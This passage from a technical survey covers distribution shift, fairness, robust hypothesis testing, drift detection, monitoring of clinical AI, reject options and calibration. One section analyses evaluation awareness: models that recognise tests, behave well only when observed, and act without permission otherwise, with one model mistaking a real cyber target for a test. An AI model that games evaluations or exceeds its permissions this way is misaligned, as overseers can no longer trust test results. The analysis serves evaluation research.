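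Training on both groups together hardly helps. The average for all infected patients is 1.9, so the threshold moves to 0.95, and the minority's miss rate falls only to 48%. A model that fits one curve to everybody is designed mainly for the majority, so using it on the minority is much like using it at a new hospital. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes use of this similarity. It proposes tests for a drop in performance between an old and a new dataset. The same tests can check for unfairness if they are given data from two groups instead, which supports Varshney's claim.

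A separate threshold for the minority removes the mismatch, but the minority is still at a disadvantage because the test separates infected from uninfected people less well in that group. The best threshold for the minority is 0.5, where both error rates are 30.9%. Lowering it to 0 would bring the minority's miss rate down to the majority's 15.9%, but half of the uninfected people in the minority would then get false alarms.

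*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, which Sanghamitra Dutta wrote with Varshney and four colleagues, applies mismatched hypothesis testing to this situation. Its measure of fairness is equal opportunity, which requires the same miss rate in every group. In its example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, where the exam is therefore a poorer guide. The paper compares error exponents. The error rates themselves are as follows:

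| Pass marks | Privileged: qualified people rejected / unqualified people accepted | Unprivileged: qualified people rejected / unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for each group (2 and 2.5) | 2.3% / 2.3% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| 2 for both | 2.3% / 2.3% | 2.3% / 15.9% |
| 2.5 for both | 6.7% / 0.6% | 6.7% / 6.7% |

Either way of equalising the rejections makes the decisions less accurate for one group. Dutta's team measures accuracy by error exponents and proves that this always happens when the data separate qualified from unqualified people better in one group than in the other.

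They then argue that developers measure accuracy against the wrong data. In a world without past discrimination, unqualified people in the unprivileged group would also average 0, and a pass mark of 2 would be both fair and the most accurate for everyone. They prove that such "ideal distributions" always exist, so fairness appears to reduce accuracy because the biased data developers have does not match the ideal data.

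The proof starts with the fair rule and constructs distributions for which that rule is the most accurate, but it doesn't show that a just world would produce those distributions. The team accepts that there may be many suitable pairs of distributions and suggests choosing the ones closest to the real data. That is a reasonable way to choose among them, but it isn't evidence of which pair a just world would produce.

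The ideal distribution also depends on the use. An employer might reasonably try to judge applicants by how they would have performed after equal schooling, but a hospital has to treat the patients it has. If infected people in the minority really average 1, a model designed for an average of 2 doesn't help the doctor and misses half of them. Researchers can measure the right distribution to design for in medicine, but choosing one for hiring is partly a moral judgement, and detection theory can only calculate the consequences of that choice.

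The team also suggests collecting more information, which works in both settings. In their example, a second measurement that averages 1 for unqualified and 2 for qualified people would reduce the unprivileged group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%. They prove that a new measurement improves the exponent exactly when it provides information about the label that the existing ones don't. They acknowledge the objection that this further burdens people who are already disadvantaged, and reply that applicants often want a chance to show more and that an institution can collect the extra information from everybody.

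*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) warns that correcting a model for distribution shift can produce unequal results if the correction ignores disparities in the training data. A model that treats groups equally in one hospital may therefore stop doing so once it is adapted to another.

### When the labels are unjust

All these calculations treat the labels as correct. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* assumes in a footnote that label bias can be ignored, and without that assumption equal miss rates may mean very little.

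The study of Epic's second version has a related weakness. Wong and colleagues checked the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's sepsis rate. But they counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. They acknowledge that this left out cases that doctors never treated.

This could mislead an audit. Suppose 100 patients in a group have sepsis and doctors overlook 40 of them. A model that warns about 84% of all the cases catches about 50 of the 60 that doctors recorded. In the audit, its miss rate is 16%, and its 34 warnings about the overlooked patients count as false alarms. A second model that has learned to ignore the same patients as the doctors might catch the same 50 and nobody else. It would look better in the audit, with the same miss rate and fewer false alarms, although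 it misses half of the patients with sepsis.

Comparing training data with deployment data would not reveal the problem either, because doctors make the same omission in both. The mismatch is between the recorded labels and the true ones, and the hospital has only the recorded ones. It would need another source of labels, such as a review of patients nobody had suspected of having sepsis.

### Tests that differ from use

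A test is also a sample from a distribution, and it can predict performance in use only if the data in use have a similar distribution. Using a model can sometimes change what a test measures. Wong and colleagues worried that sepsis alerts might prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would cause some of those patients to be recorded as sepsis cases and make the model look more accurate. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests any such effect was small.

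A language model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run, measured by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was probably in a test. The true rate could be higher, since a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

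Suppose a model acts without permission in 5% of tasks, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises a random 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 4.0%, and if it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%. An increase from 2% to 20.6% therefore lowers the measured rate by less than one percentage point when recognition is random. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour are often the ones that look most artificial. If the model would misbehave in only a fifth of the scenarios and recognises exactly those as tests, evaluators will measure a rate of zero.

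Running more tests doesn't help, because a clean record limits the failure rate only for situations that the model would also take for tests.

A model that tries to tell a test from real use is in effect doing a hypothesis test, so the same theory applies. If tests and real tasks came from the same distribution, no model could do better than guessing. If they differ slightly at every step, the clues accumulate. With independent clues and an error exponent $E$ of 0.005 per step, the factor $e^{-nE}$ is 0.95 after $n = 10$ steps but 0.007 after 1,000. Long tasks give evaluators more chances to see a failure, but they also make it easier for the model to work out whether it is being tested.

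A model can also mistake a real target for part of a test, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Training a model to believe it is always in a test would therefore not make it safe, and training it to ignore whether it is in a test would leave it without a reason to stop when the target is real.

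## Correcting for mismatch and detecting it in use

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere usually has some data on its own patients, perhaps thousands of blood results, even if doctors have not yet confirmed which patients had infections. If the hospital can work out how its patients differ from those in the training data, it can often correct the model. Otherwise, the developer can design the model to tolerate a range of conditions, and the hospital can keep testing for changes.

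### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but each result means what it did before. Let $p(x)$ be the density of features in training and $q(x)$ the density in deployment. The expected loss at the new hospital is

$$\iint q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,L\,dx\,dy = \iint p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L\,dx\,dy$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each case's loss weighted by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. The developer can therefore use only the old labels to estimate the loss at the new hospital and train a model to minimise it, a method statisticians call importance weighting.

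Suppose the training data contain 900 adults and 100 children, and half of the new hospital's patients are children. Each child in the training data gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each adult a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. With many features, the densities of the training and new data are unknown, but the University of Pennsylvania lecture shows how to estimate their ratio. The developer mixes equal numbers of training and new cases and trains a classifier, or discriminator, to tell them apart. If $r(x)$ is the probability that a case in this mix with features $x$ came from the training data, then $w(x) = 1/r(x) - 1$. If nine in ten cases with certain features come from the new hospital, training cases with those features get a weight of 9.

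Large weights make the estimate less reliable because it then depends on a few cases. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

The 1,000 patients in the example have an effective sample size of about 360. If only ten of them had been children, it would be about 40. The loss grows with the number of features that shift. When the mean of a normally distributed feature with a variance of 1 shifts by $d$, the effective sample size is multiplied by about $e^{-d^2}$, and the factors for independent features multiply. Ten independent features that each shift by half a standard deviation reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 cases to about 82.

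Weighting fails if the training data contain no children, since no weight can make up for missing cases. It matters less for a flexible model with plenty of data, which can learn the right answer for each kind of patient. It helps most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient well.

### Correcting for a changed infection rate

Prior shift is easier to correct. If infections become rarer but infected patients look the same, the hospital multiplies the model's odds of infection by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. In the one-measurement example, if the infection rate falls from 50% to 5%, the odds for a result of 2 fall from 7.4 to $7.4 \times 0.05/0.95 = 0.39$.

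The hospital can estimate the new infection rate $\pi$ from how often the model warns. With the threshold at 1, the model warns about 84.1% of infected patients and 15.9% of the others, so the overall share of patients with a warning is

$$0.841\,\pi + 0.159\,(1 - \pi)$$

If the model warns about 19.3% of patients, $\pi$ is about 5%. With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 3.6 percentage points. That precision is usually good enough, because small errors in the prior do little harm.

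The method works only if the shift is a prior shift. Suppose half the patients are still infected, but infected patients' results now average 1 instead of 2. The model then warns about 32.9% of patients, and the formula gives an infection rate of 25%. The hospital would raise its threshold to 1.55 when it should lower it to 0.5, which would increase its error rate from 32.9% to 38.5%. It could catch the mistake by checking the variance of the results, which would be 1.75 if the infection rate had fallen to 25% but is 1.25 here.

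Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2024), in *Universal Neyman–Pearson classification with a partially known hypothesis*, consider a hospital that knows exactly what uninfected patients look like but has only a small sample of infected ones. Hoeffding's test doesn't use that sample, while a likelihood ratio test would treat it as fully accurate. They combine the two into a test that achieves the best possible error exponents once the sample is large enough relative to the number of observations per patient. The exponent for false alarms holds whatever the sample contains, so an unrepresentative sample can only slow the decline in misses. The combined test also avoids the extra false alarms of Hoeffding's test. With four possible outcomes per observation and 100 observations, Hoeffding's test gives roughly 100 times as many false alarms as the likelihood ratio test, although their exponents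 are equal.

### Designing for the worst case

A designer who knows nothing about the infection rate can choose the threshold with the lowest worst-case loss. When both errors are equally serious, that threshold is 1, which gives a 15.9% error rate at every hospital. Moving it would raise the error rate among either infected or uninfected patients, and a hospital might have mostly patients from the group with more errors. But where only 5% of patients are infected, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate nearly 12 percentage points higher than the best threshold would.

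The minimax rule can be even more cautious when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the minimax threshold is about 0.05, and the hospital would warn 48% of its uninfected patients.

Even vague knowledge of the infection rate helps a lot. If the designer is sure that no more than 20% of patients are infected, the minimax threshold rises from 1 to 1.69. At a hospital with 5% infected, the error rate is then 6.2%, much closer to the lowest possible rate of 4.0%.

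### Clipping the evidence

Minimax design can also protect against faulty measurements. Suppose five measurements of an uninfected patient are −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 9, and the 9 is due to a fault in the analyser. The first four favour "no infection", but the 9 alone multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e^{16}$, so the final ratio is about 6,600 to 1 in favour of infection.

The Swiss statistician Peter Huber published a remedy in 1965. He assumed that a small fraction of observations could come from any distribution at all, and looked for the two distributions within those limits that are hardest to tell apart. As *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) explains, testing then reduces to a likelihood ratio test between that pair. In the notation of *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024), the ratio for each observation is

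$$\max\left\{c',\ \min\left\{c'',\ \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right\}\right\}$$

This is the ordinary likelihood ratio, except that it can't go above $c''$ or below $c'$. If up to 5% of the blood measurements may be faulty, $c''$ is about 6.6 and $c'$ is its reciprocal. No single measurement can then change the odds by more than a factor of about 6.6 in either direction, and the five measurements together give odds of about 100 to 1 against infection.

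On clean data, clipping reduces the error exponent from 0.5 to about 0.44, so the hospital would need about 13% more measurements. But the clipped test is minimax for any finite number of observations, according to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026). *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) reports that engineers widely use such tests, especially against outliers.

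But clipping does not protect against a model that is slightly wrong everywhere. If infected patients average 0.8 instead of 2, few results are extreme, and the clipped test still drifts towards "no infection" as measurements accumulate. Other tests are designed for such errors, but their guarantees are weaker. When relative entropy measures the possible error, a test that is minimax for every number of observations does not always exist. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2015) combines clipping with protection against small modelling errors, but the combined test is guaranteed to be minimax only for a single observation.

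### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same idea to training. Instead of the average loss on the training data, the developer minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within some distance $r$ of them:

$$\min_h\ \max_{P:\ d(P,\,P_{\text{train}}) \le r}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(y, h(x))\big]$$

In the blood test, suppose the designer thinks infected patients could average anything from 1 to 3. The worst case is 1, and the best threshold for it is 0.5. Compared with a threshold of 1, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points if the average is 1. It raises the error rate by 2.9 points if the average is 2, and by 6.7 points if it is 3.

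Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive upper bounds that express this trade-off. For plain training, part of the bound is proportional to the distance between the training and deployment distributions. With DRO, only the distance beyond $r$ counts towards that part, but the bound gains a penalty that grows with $r$. Choosing $r$ well therefore requires some idea of how large the shift will be.

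They also simulated a shop that stocks two products, where running out of the second is more costly. DRO ordered more of the second product, which worked well when demand for that product rose. But when demand rose mainly for the first product and the shop had overestimated the change, DRO did worse than plain training. In another simulation, with ten shops and cheap stock, overestimating the rise in demand again made DRO much worse than plain training. An alternative, robust satisficing, sets a tolerable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow with the shift. It did better when the direction of the change was known but its size was badly underestimated.

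On real data, robust training has rarely beaten plain training by much. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes a sepsis task on which accuracy fell from 98.8% on familiar data to 92.5% on shifted data for both DRO and an ordinary neural network. LightGBM, a standard method that combines decision trees, scored slightly higher on the shifted data, at 92.8%. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that robust algorithms were no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its settings mattered more than the choice of $r$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also shows how much the type of model matters. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy on the worst-served group was 44.7% for a plain network and 47.5% for TabICL, a network pretrained on many tables,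 without robust training.

The case for robust training is stronger when the developer knows which groups to protect. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) changed the mix of education levels between training and test data on incomes. Plain training classified only 8% of people in the worst-served group correctly, and standard DRO also did very poorly. A method that accounted for the groups did better than both. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons on natural shifts, because the researchers created the shift themselves to test their own method.

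### Testing whether the data have changed

A hospital can't prepare for every change, so it also needs to notice changes when they happen. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways to do this without labels. All of them end in a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on images with thousands of pixels, so the researchers first reduced each image to a few numbers.

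Their most successful method used the output of the model the hospital would already have. A classifier that recognises ten kinds of object gives ten probabilities for each image. For each probability, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. Running ten tests gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 5%.

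Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton applied many artificial shifts, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class, to two image collections. The table gives the share of shifts that three of their methods each detected.

| What the test compares | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
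| Accuracy of a discriminator between old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The discriminator also estimates importance weights. If nothing has changed, it does no better than chance, so the hospital raises an alarm if the discriminator classifies at least 59 of 100 held-out cases correctly, or 527 of 1,000. It did badly when there were few images because it needs some of them for training.

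Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones. The output probabilities revealed 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but revealed the same share of small shifts only with 10,000. Removing images of one class, a kind of prior shift, usually went undetected in samples of fewer than 1,000 images.

Many of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. In one collection, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The test easily detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The test even detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the new cases that the discriminator rates as least like the old ones, then checking the model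 on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with far fewer labels than checking every case would require. The method still needs some labels, and the cases that look strangest may not be typical of the rest.

### Testing for harm

Later methods try to detect only shifts that could make the model's predictions worse. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) presents one such method, the Detectron. It trains several new classifiers to agree with the hospital's model on the training data but disagree with it on a batch of new cases. The classifiers can't disagree much if the training data largely determine how to classify the new cases, so if they can disagree freely, the model's predictions for those cases are not well supported by what it learned.

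Ginsberg sets the alarm level by running the same procedure 100 times on unseen cases from the original distribution and measuring how much disagreement is normal. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Detectron identified a subtle shift between two image collections 83% of the time from only 50 images. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes it as the strongest method of its kind for fewer than 100 samples. The training must be timed carefully, because classifiers that train for too long learn to disagree about everything, including familiar cases.

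Ginsberg also tested the Detectron on heart disease records from different hospitals, where each feature had a similar distribution but a model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42. A score below chance suggests that the relation between the features and the disease may have changed too, although the theory behind the Detectron assumes that this relation stays the same.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that methods like the Detectron need the training data after deployment and can't guarantee few false alarms when a shift is harmless. It proves that its own method, D3M, detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other recent approaches. One trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors, and the other adapts to mild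 shifts and raises an alarm for severe ones.

The cause of a shift also matters. If average blood results fall, the hospital may be seeing healthier patients, or a laboratory may have started reporting in different units. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed shift on old labelled data, treating population changes and data faults separately. This lets them estimate the model's current performance and how much repairing the faults would improve it. In their experiments, which used simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

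### Detecting single unfamiliar inputs

A two-sample test needs a batch of cases, but a hospital may also want to know whether a particular patient is unlike any in the training data. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection and usually report the AUC, with unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. For safety-critical uses, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) recommends reporting the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

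A detector with a fairly high AUC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for OpenMax, an established detector, on a classifier of everyday photographs. OpenMax had an average AUC of 0.89, but it missed 34% of unfamiliar images, and 48% of those from the collection most similar to the familiar images. Suppose a hospital used a detector with the same error rates, and 10 of every 1,000 patients were unfamiliar. The detector would flag about 7 of those 10, along with about 50 ordinary patients.

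Detectors' performance also varies widely between kinds of data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors in 17 domains. The detector with the best average, which measures an input's distance from the training data, failed badly on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The detector whose worst result was better than any other detector's still failed on two other collections. So a hospital can't assume that the detector that did best in a published comparison will work on its own patients.

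The comparisons used to test detectors can be wrong too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.326, well below chance, on a standard set of documents. The supposedly unfamiliar documents belonged to a class the model had been trained on, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. The researchers devised a check for this error, ran it on 24 standard pairs of datasets, and found no sign that the usual way of constructing such tests causes it.

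A more basic objection is that a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a similar complaint in its title. In the blood test with half the patients infected, the most common result is 1, where the model can do no better than chance. A result of 6 is extremely rare, but the odds of infection are then about 22,000 to 1. A detector would flag the 6 and accept the 1. Flagging the 6 would be right if the analyser might be faulty, but the detector can't replace an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty.

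### The false-alarm budget

Researchers generally evaluate a shift test once, while a hospital may run it every day. If nothing has changed and each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

if the tests are independent. The hospital should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and ten times as many if it tests ten groups of patients separately. Staff would soon learn to ignore them.

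To keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 days at 5%, the hospital has to run each test at a significance level of about 0.17%. It then needs about 2.3 times as many patients per test to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given change in an average. Testing weekly instead of daily would give it more patients per test and fewer chances of a false alarm, but it might notice a serious failure several days later.

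Anytime-valid tests let a hospital check for a change as often as it likes. The hospital starts with a score of 1. For each new patient, it multiplies the score by the ratio of the result's probability under a specified change to its probability under no change. If nothing has changed, the expected score remains 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A single faulty measurement could push the score past 20, so *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* develops a version that clips the ratios.

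*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a model's error rate. Its method combines a few true labels with many labels predicted by another model, and raises an alarm when the error rate has almost certainly risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds even if the predicted labels are poor.

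### A proposal for monitoring clinical AI

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for monitoring after deployment for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Checks are often manual and occasional, so a model may harm patients before anyone notices that it has become worse.

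They propose to treat monitoring as two separate questions. One is whether the data have changed, where the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the data contradict it, is that the old and new distributions are identical. The other is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount $\tau$. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's performance before and after deployment, the hypotheses are

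$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

The hospital looks for a change in the data, tests performance if it finds one, and then identifies the patients affected. To avoid missing a failure that affects only a small group, Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions has changed across different kinds of patient.

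Separating the two questions is sensible because many shifts are harmless. But the performance test may need many labels. Suppose the blood test's accuracy was 84% and the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points. With about 80 labelled patients, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 17 points, but it needs about 2,600 for the same chance of detecting a fall of 7 points.

This test assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a hospital with 20 labels will nearly always pass. Dolin and colleagues' description of it as useful for demonstrating sustained performance is therefore not quite right. To demonstrate that the model still works, the hospital should assume an unacceptable loss and test whether the data rule it out. A shortage of labels would then make the model less likely to pass.

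They reject some rival methods because those methods assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is unrealistic in hospitals. Their own tests make the stronger assumption that patients are independent and come from one distribution. An influenza outbreak would violate that assumption and could cause more false alarms than the stated 5%. Their proposal also excludes generative models, such as chatbots, and covers only predictive ones, whose answers are easier to mark right or wrong.

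### Changes that need labels to detect

No test of unlabelled data can detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs keep the same distribution. Suppose that at first half of the hospital's blood results come from uninfected patients and follow a curve centred on 0, and half come from infected patients and follow a curve centred on 2. Then a harmless virus starts to raise the measurement in some uninfected people, while a new strain of infection leaves it low. Now 10% of the patients on the upper curve are uninfected and 10% of those on the lower curve are infected. The distribution of results is the same as before, but the error rate has risen from 15.9% to 22.7%.

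No test could detect this from unlabelled results, even a million of them. With about 200 labelled results, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting it. It could collect these in ten weeks by thoroughly examining 20 patients a week. It would have to choose the patients at random, including those whom neither the model nor a doctor suspected of having an infection, because most patients with the new strain are in that group.

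## When the decision passes between model and person

Some changes show up only after doctors have examined patients, and until then the model keeps predicting. A hospital can limit the harm by having the model pass doubtful cases to a doctor, or by having a doctor make every decision with the model's advice. The first depends on how well the model identifies doubtful cases, and the second on how well the doctor judges how much to trust the advice.

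### Chow's rule

A model with a reject option abstains when it is too likely to be wrong. Chow (1957) worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should do this, by assigning costs to errors and rejections. Suppose an error costs 1 and passing the case to a person costs $c$. If the model's most likely answer has probability $q$, answering costs $1-q$ on average. The model should therefore abstain when

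$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.1$, the model answers only when it assigns one diagnosis a probability above 90%. In the one-measurement example with half the patients infected, it refers patients with results between about −0.1 and 2.1 to a doctor. It refers 52% of patients this way and misdiagnoses about 1.8% of all patients, and the expected loss falls from 0.159 to 0.070.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model can follow this rule without exact probabilities, because it only has to determine which side of the limits $c$ and $1-c$ a probability is on. The limits move if the two errors have different penalties. If the penalty is 19 for a miss and still 1 for a false alarm, the model should clear a patient only when the chance of infection is below about 0.5%.

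The cost of abstaining has to include the doctor's mistakes as well as their time. If a hospital's doctors would be wrong about 16% of the referred patients, a cost of 0.1 is too low.

### Confident errors

Now suppose infected patients average 1 instead of 2, and the model still uses its old limits.

| | Model always answers, assumptions right | Model can abstain, assumptions right | Model can abstain, infected patients average 1 |
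|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patients referred | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Uninfected patients given a false alarm | 15.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Infected patients referred | 0% | 52.1% | 72.8% |
| Infected patients wrongly cleared | 15.9% | 1.8% | 13.6% |
| Expected cost | 0.159 | 0.070 | 0.139 |

Of the patients the model clears, 23% now have an infection, when the hospital expected about 4%. Letting the model abstain is still much better than making it always answer, which would give an average loss of 0.329 per patient. But sending every patient to a doctor would give a loss of 0.1 each, so the hospital would now do better without the model. With the true average, Chow's rule would refer 95% of patients. The share of patients referred rises from 52% to 62%, a warning sign the hospital can detect without labels.

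Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate reject threshold for each class. The hospital could then require more certainty to clear a patient than to issue a warning, but it would need labelled patient data to work out how much more.

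The model's confidence is even less reliable where it has no training data. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the decision boundary and high confidence far from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this makes sense only where there are plenty of training cases. Elsewhere, the boundary's position and the distance from it depend on the model's built-in assumptions. If no patient in the training data had a blood result above 5, the model would still calculate odds of about 66 million to 1 in favour of infection for a patient with a result of 10, based entirely on the normal curves it assumes.

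*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't separate the classes, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. Chow's rule rejects only ambiguous cases. A separate filter in front of the model can reject novel cases, but it usually can't detect ambiguous ones because it doesn't use the model's output.

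With several measurements of one patient, a detector can also abstain when the data fit neither hypothesis. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) study a test of this kind in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, for data that an adversary may have altered. The test picks a hypothesis only if the observations are close enough to what that hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hospital takes 25 blood measurements and infected patients average 0.8 rather than the assumed 2. The ordinary likelihood ratio test misses 84% of infections. A test that answers only if the average is within 0.6 of either 0 or 2 misses 16% and refers almost all the others. If the assumptions are right, it refers only about 0.3% of patients unnecessarily. This doesn't work with a single measurement, because a result of 0.8 is unremarkable in either group.

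There is also a more general, theoretical reason to let a model abstain. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary distribution shift unless it makes structural assumptions or sometimes abstains.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size.

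A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which cases to refer. If 5% of patients have an infection and the model gives everyone a 5% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish infected patients from the rest. A model can also lose its calibration when the infection rate changes. The model in the example issues a warning only when it puts the chance of infection at 90% or higher, but if the infection rate falls from 50% to 5%, more than 40% of its warnings are false alarms.

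In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) distinguish the size of a model's confidence scores from their order. Many calibration methods stretch or shrink all the scores without reordering them. A hospital that refers the half of its cases with the lowest scores therefore refers the same patients before and after such a correction. The correction does help under Chow's rule, because the rule compares each score with a fixed limit. In experiments on photographs, temperature scaling, a popular correction, improved calibration but hardly improved the choice of cases. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, because it reordered the scores.

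Abstention became less effective at separating easy cases from hard ones when the data shifted. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same with satellite images. They tested 16 pretrained networks on images with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks were still so confident that a confidence threshold would have accepted nearly every image. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images brought almost no benefit when the corruption was severe. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, didn't help. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

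The corruptions were artificial. The researchers also trained only a small final layer on top of each network, so fully retrained networks might do better. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on a network's internal representation of an image, such as its distance from the training images. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats abstention as a likelihood ratio test and reports better results than existing methods under several kinds of shift.

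### Whether language models know when to abstain

A company could use a language model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence by its average squared difference from the outcome. Under this rule, a model that claims 90% confidence loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, which is encouraging but weak evidence for comparing models with people.

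Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A developer who lowered every confidence score to correct the average would therefore make the models even more underconfident on easy questions.

Research mathematics is a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit excluded 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probability estimates distinguished the problems it settled from the others with an AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide which proofs to read first, but would still need to check each proof before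 accepting it. The AUC might have been higher if the set had included problems the model considered hopeless.

Some questions have no answer, and a model should say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without it. These two models sometimes gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, although *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to be better at it.

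AbstentionBench tested models including GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. But one probable cause of failures to abstain may still matter. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of a model from successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for abstaining when it can't answer correctly.

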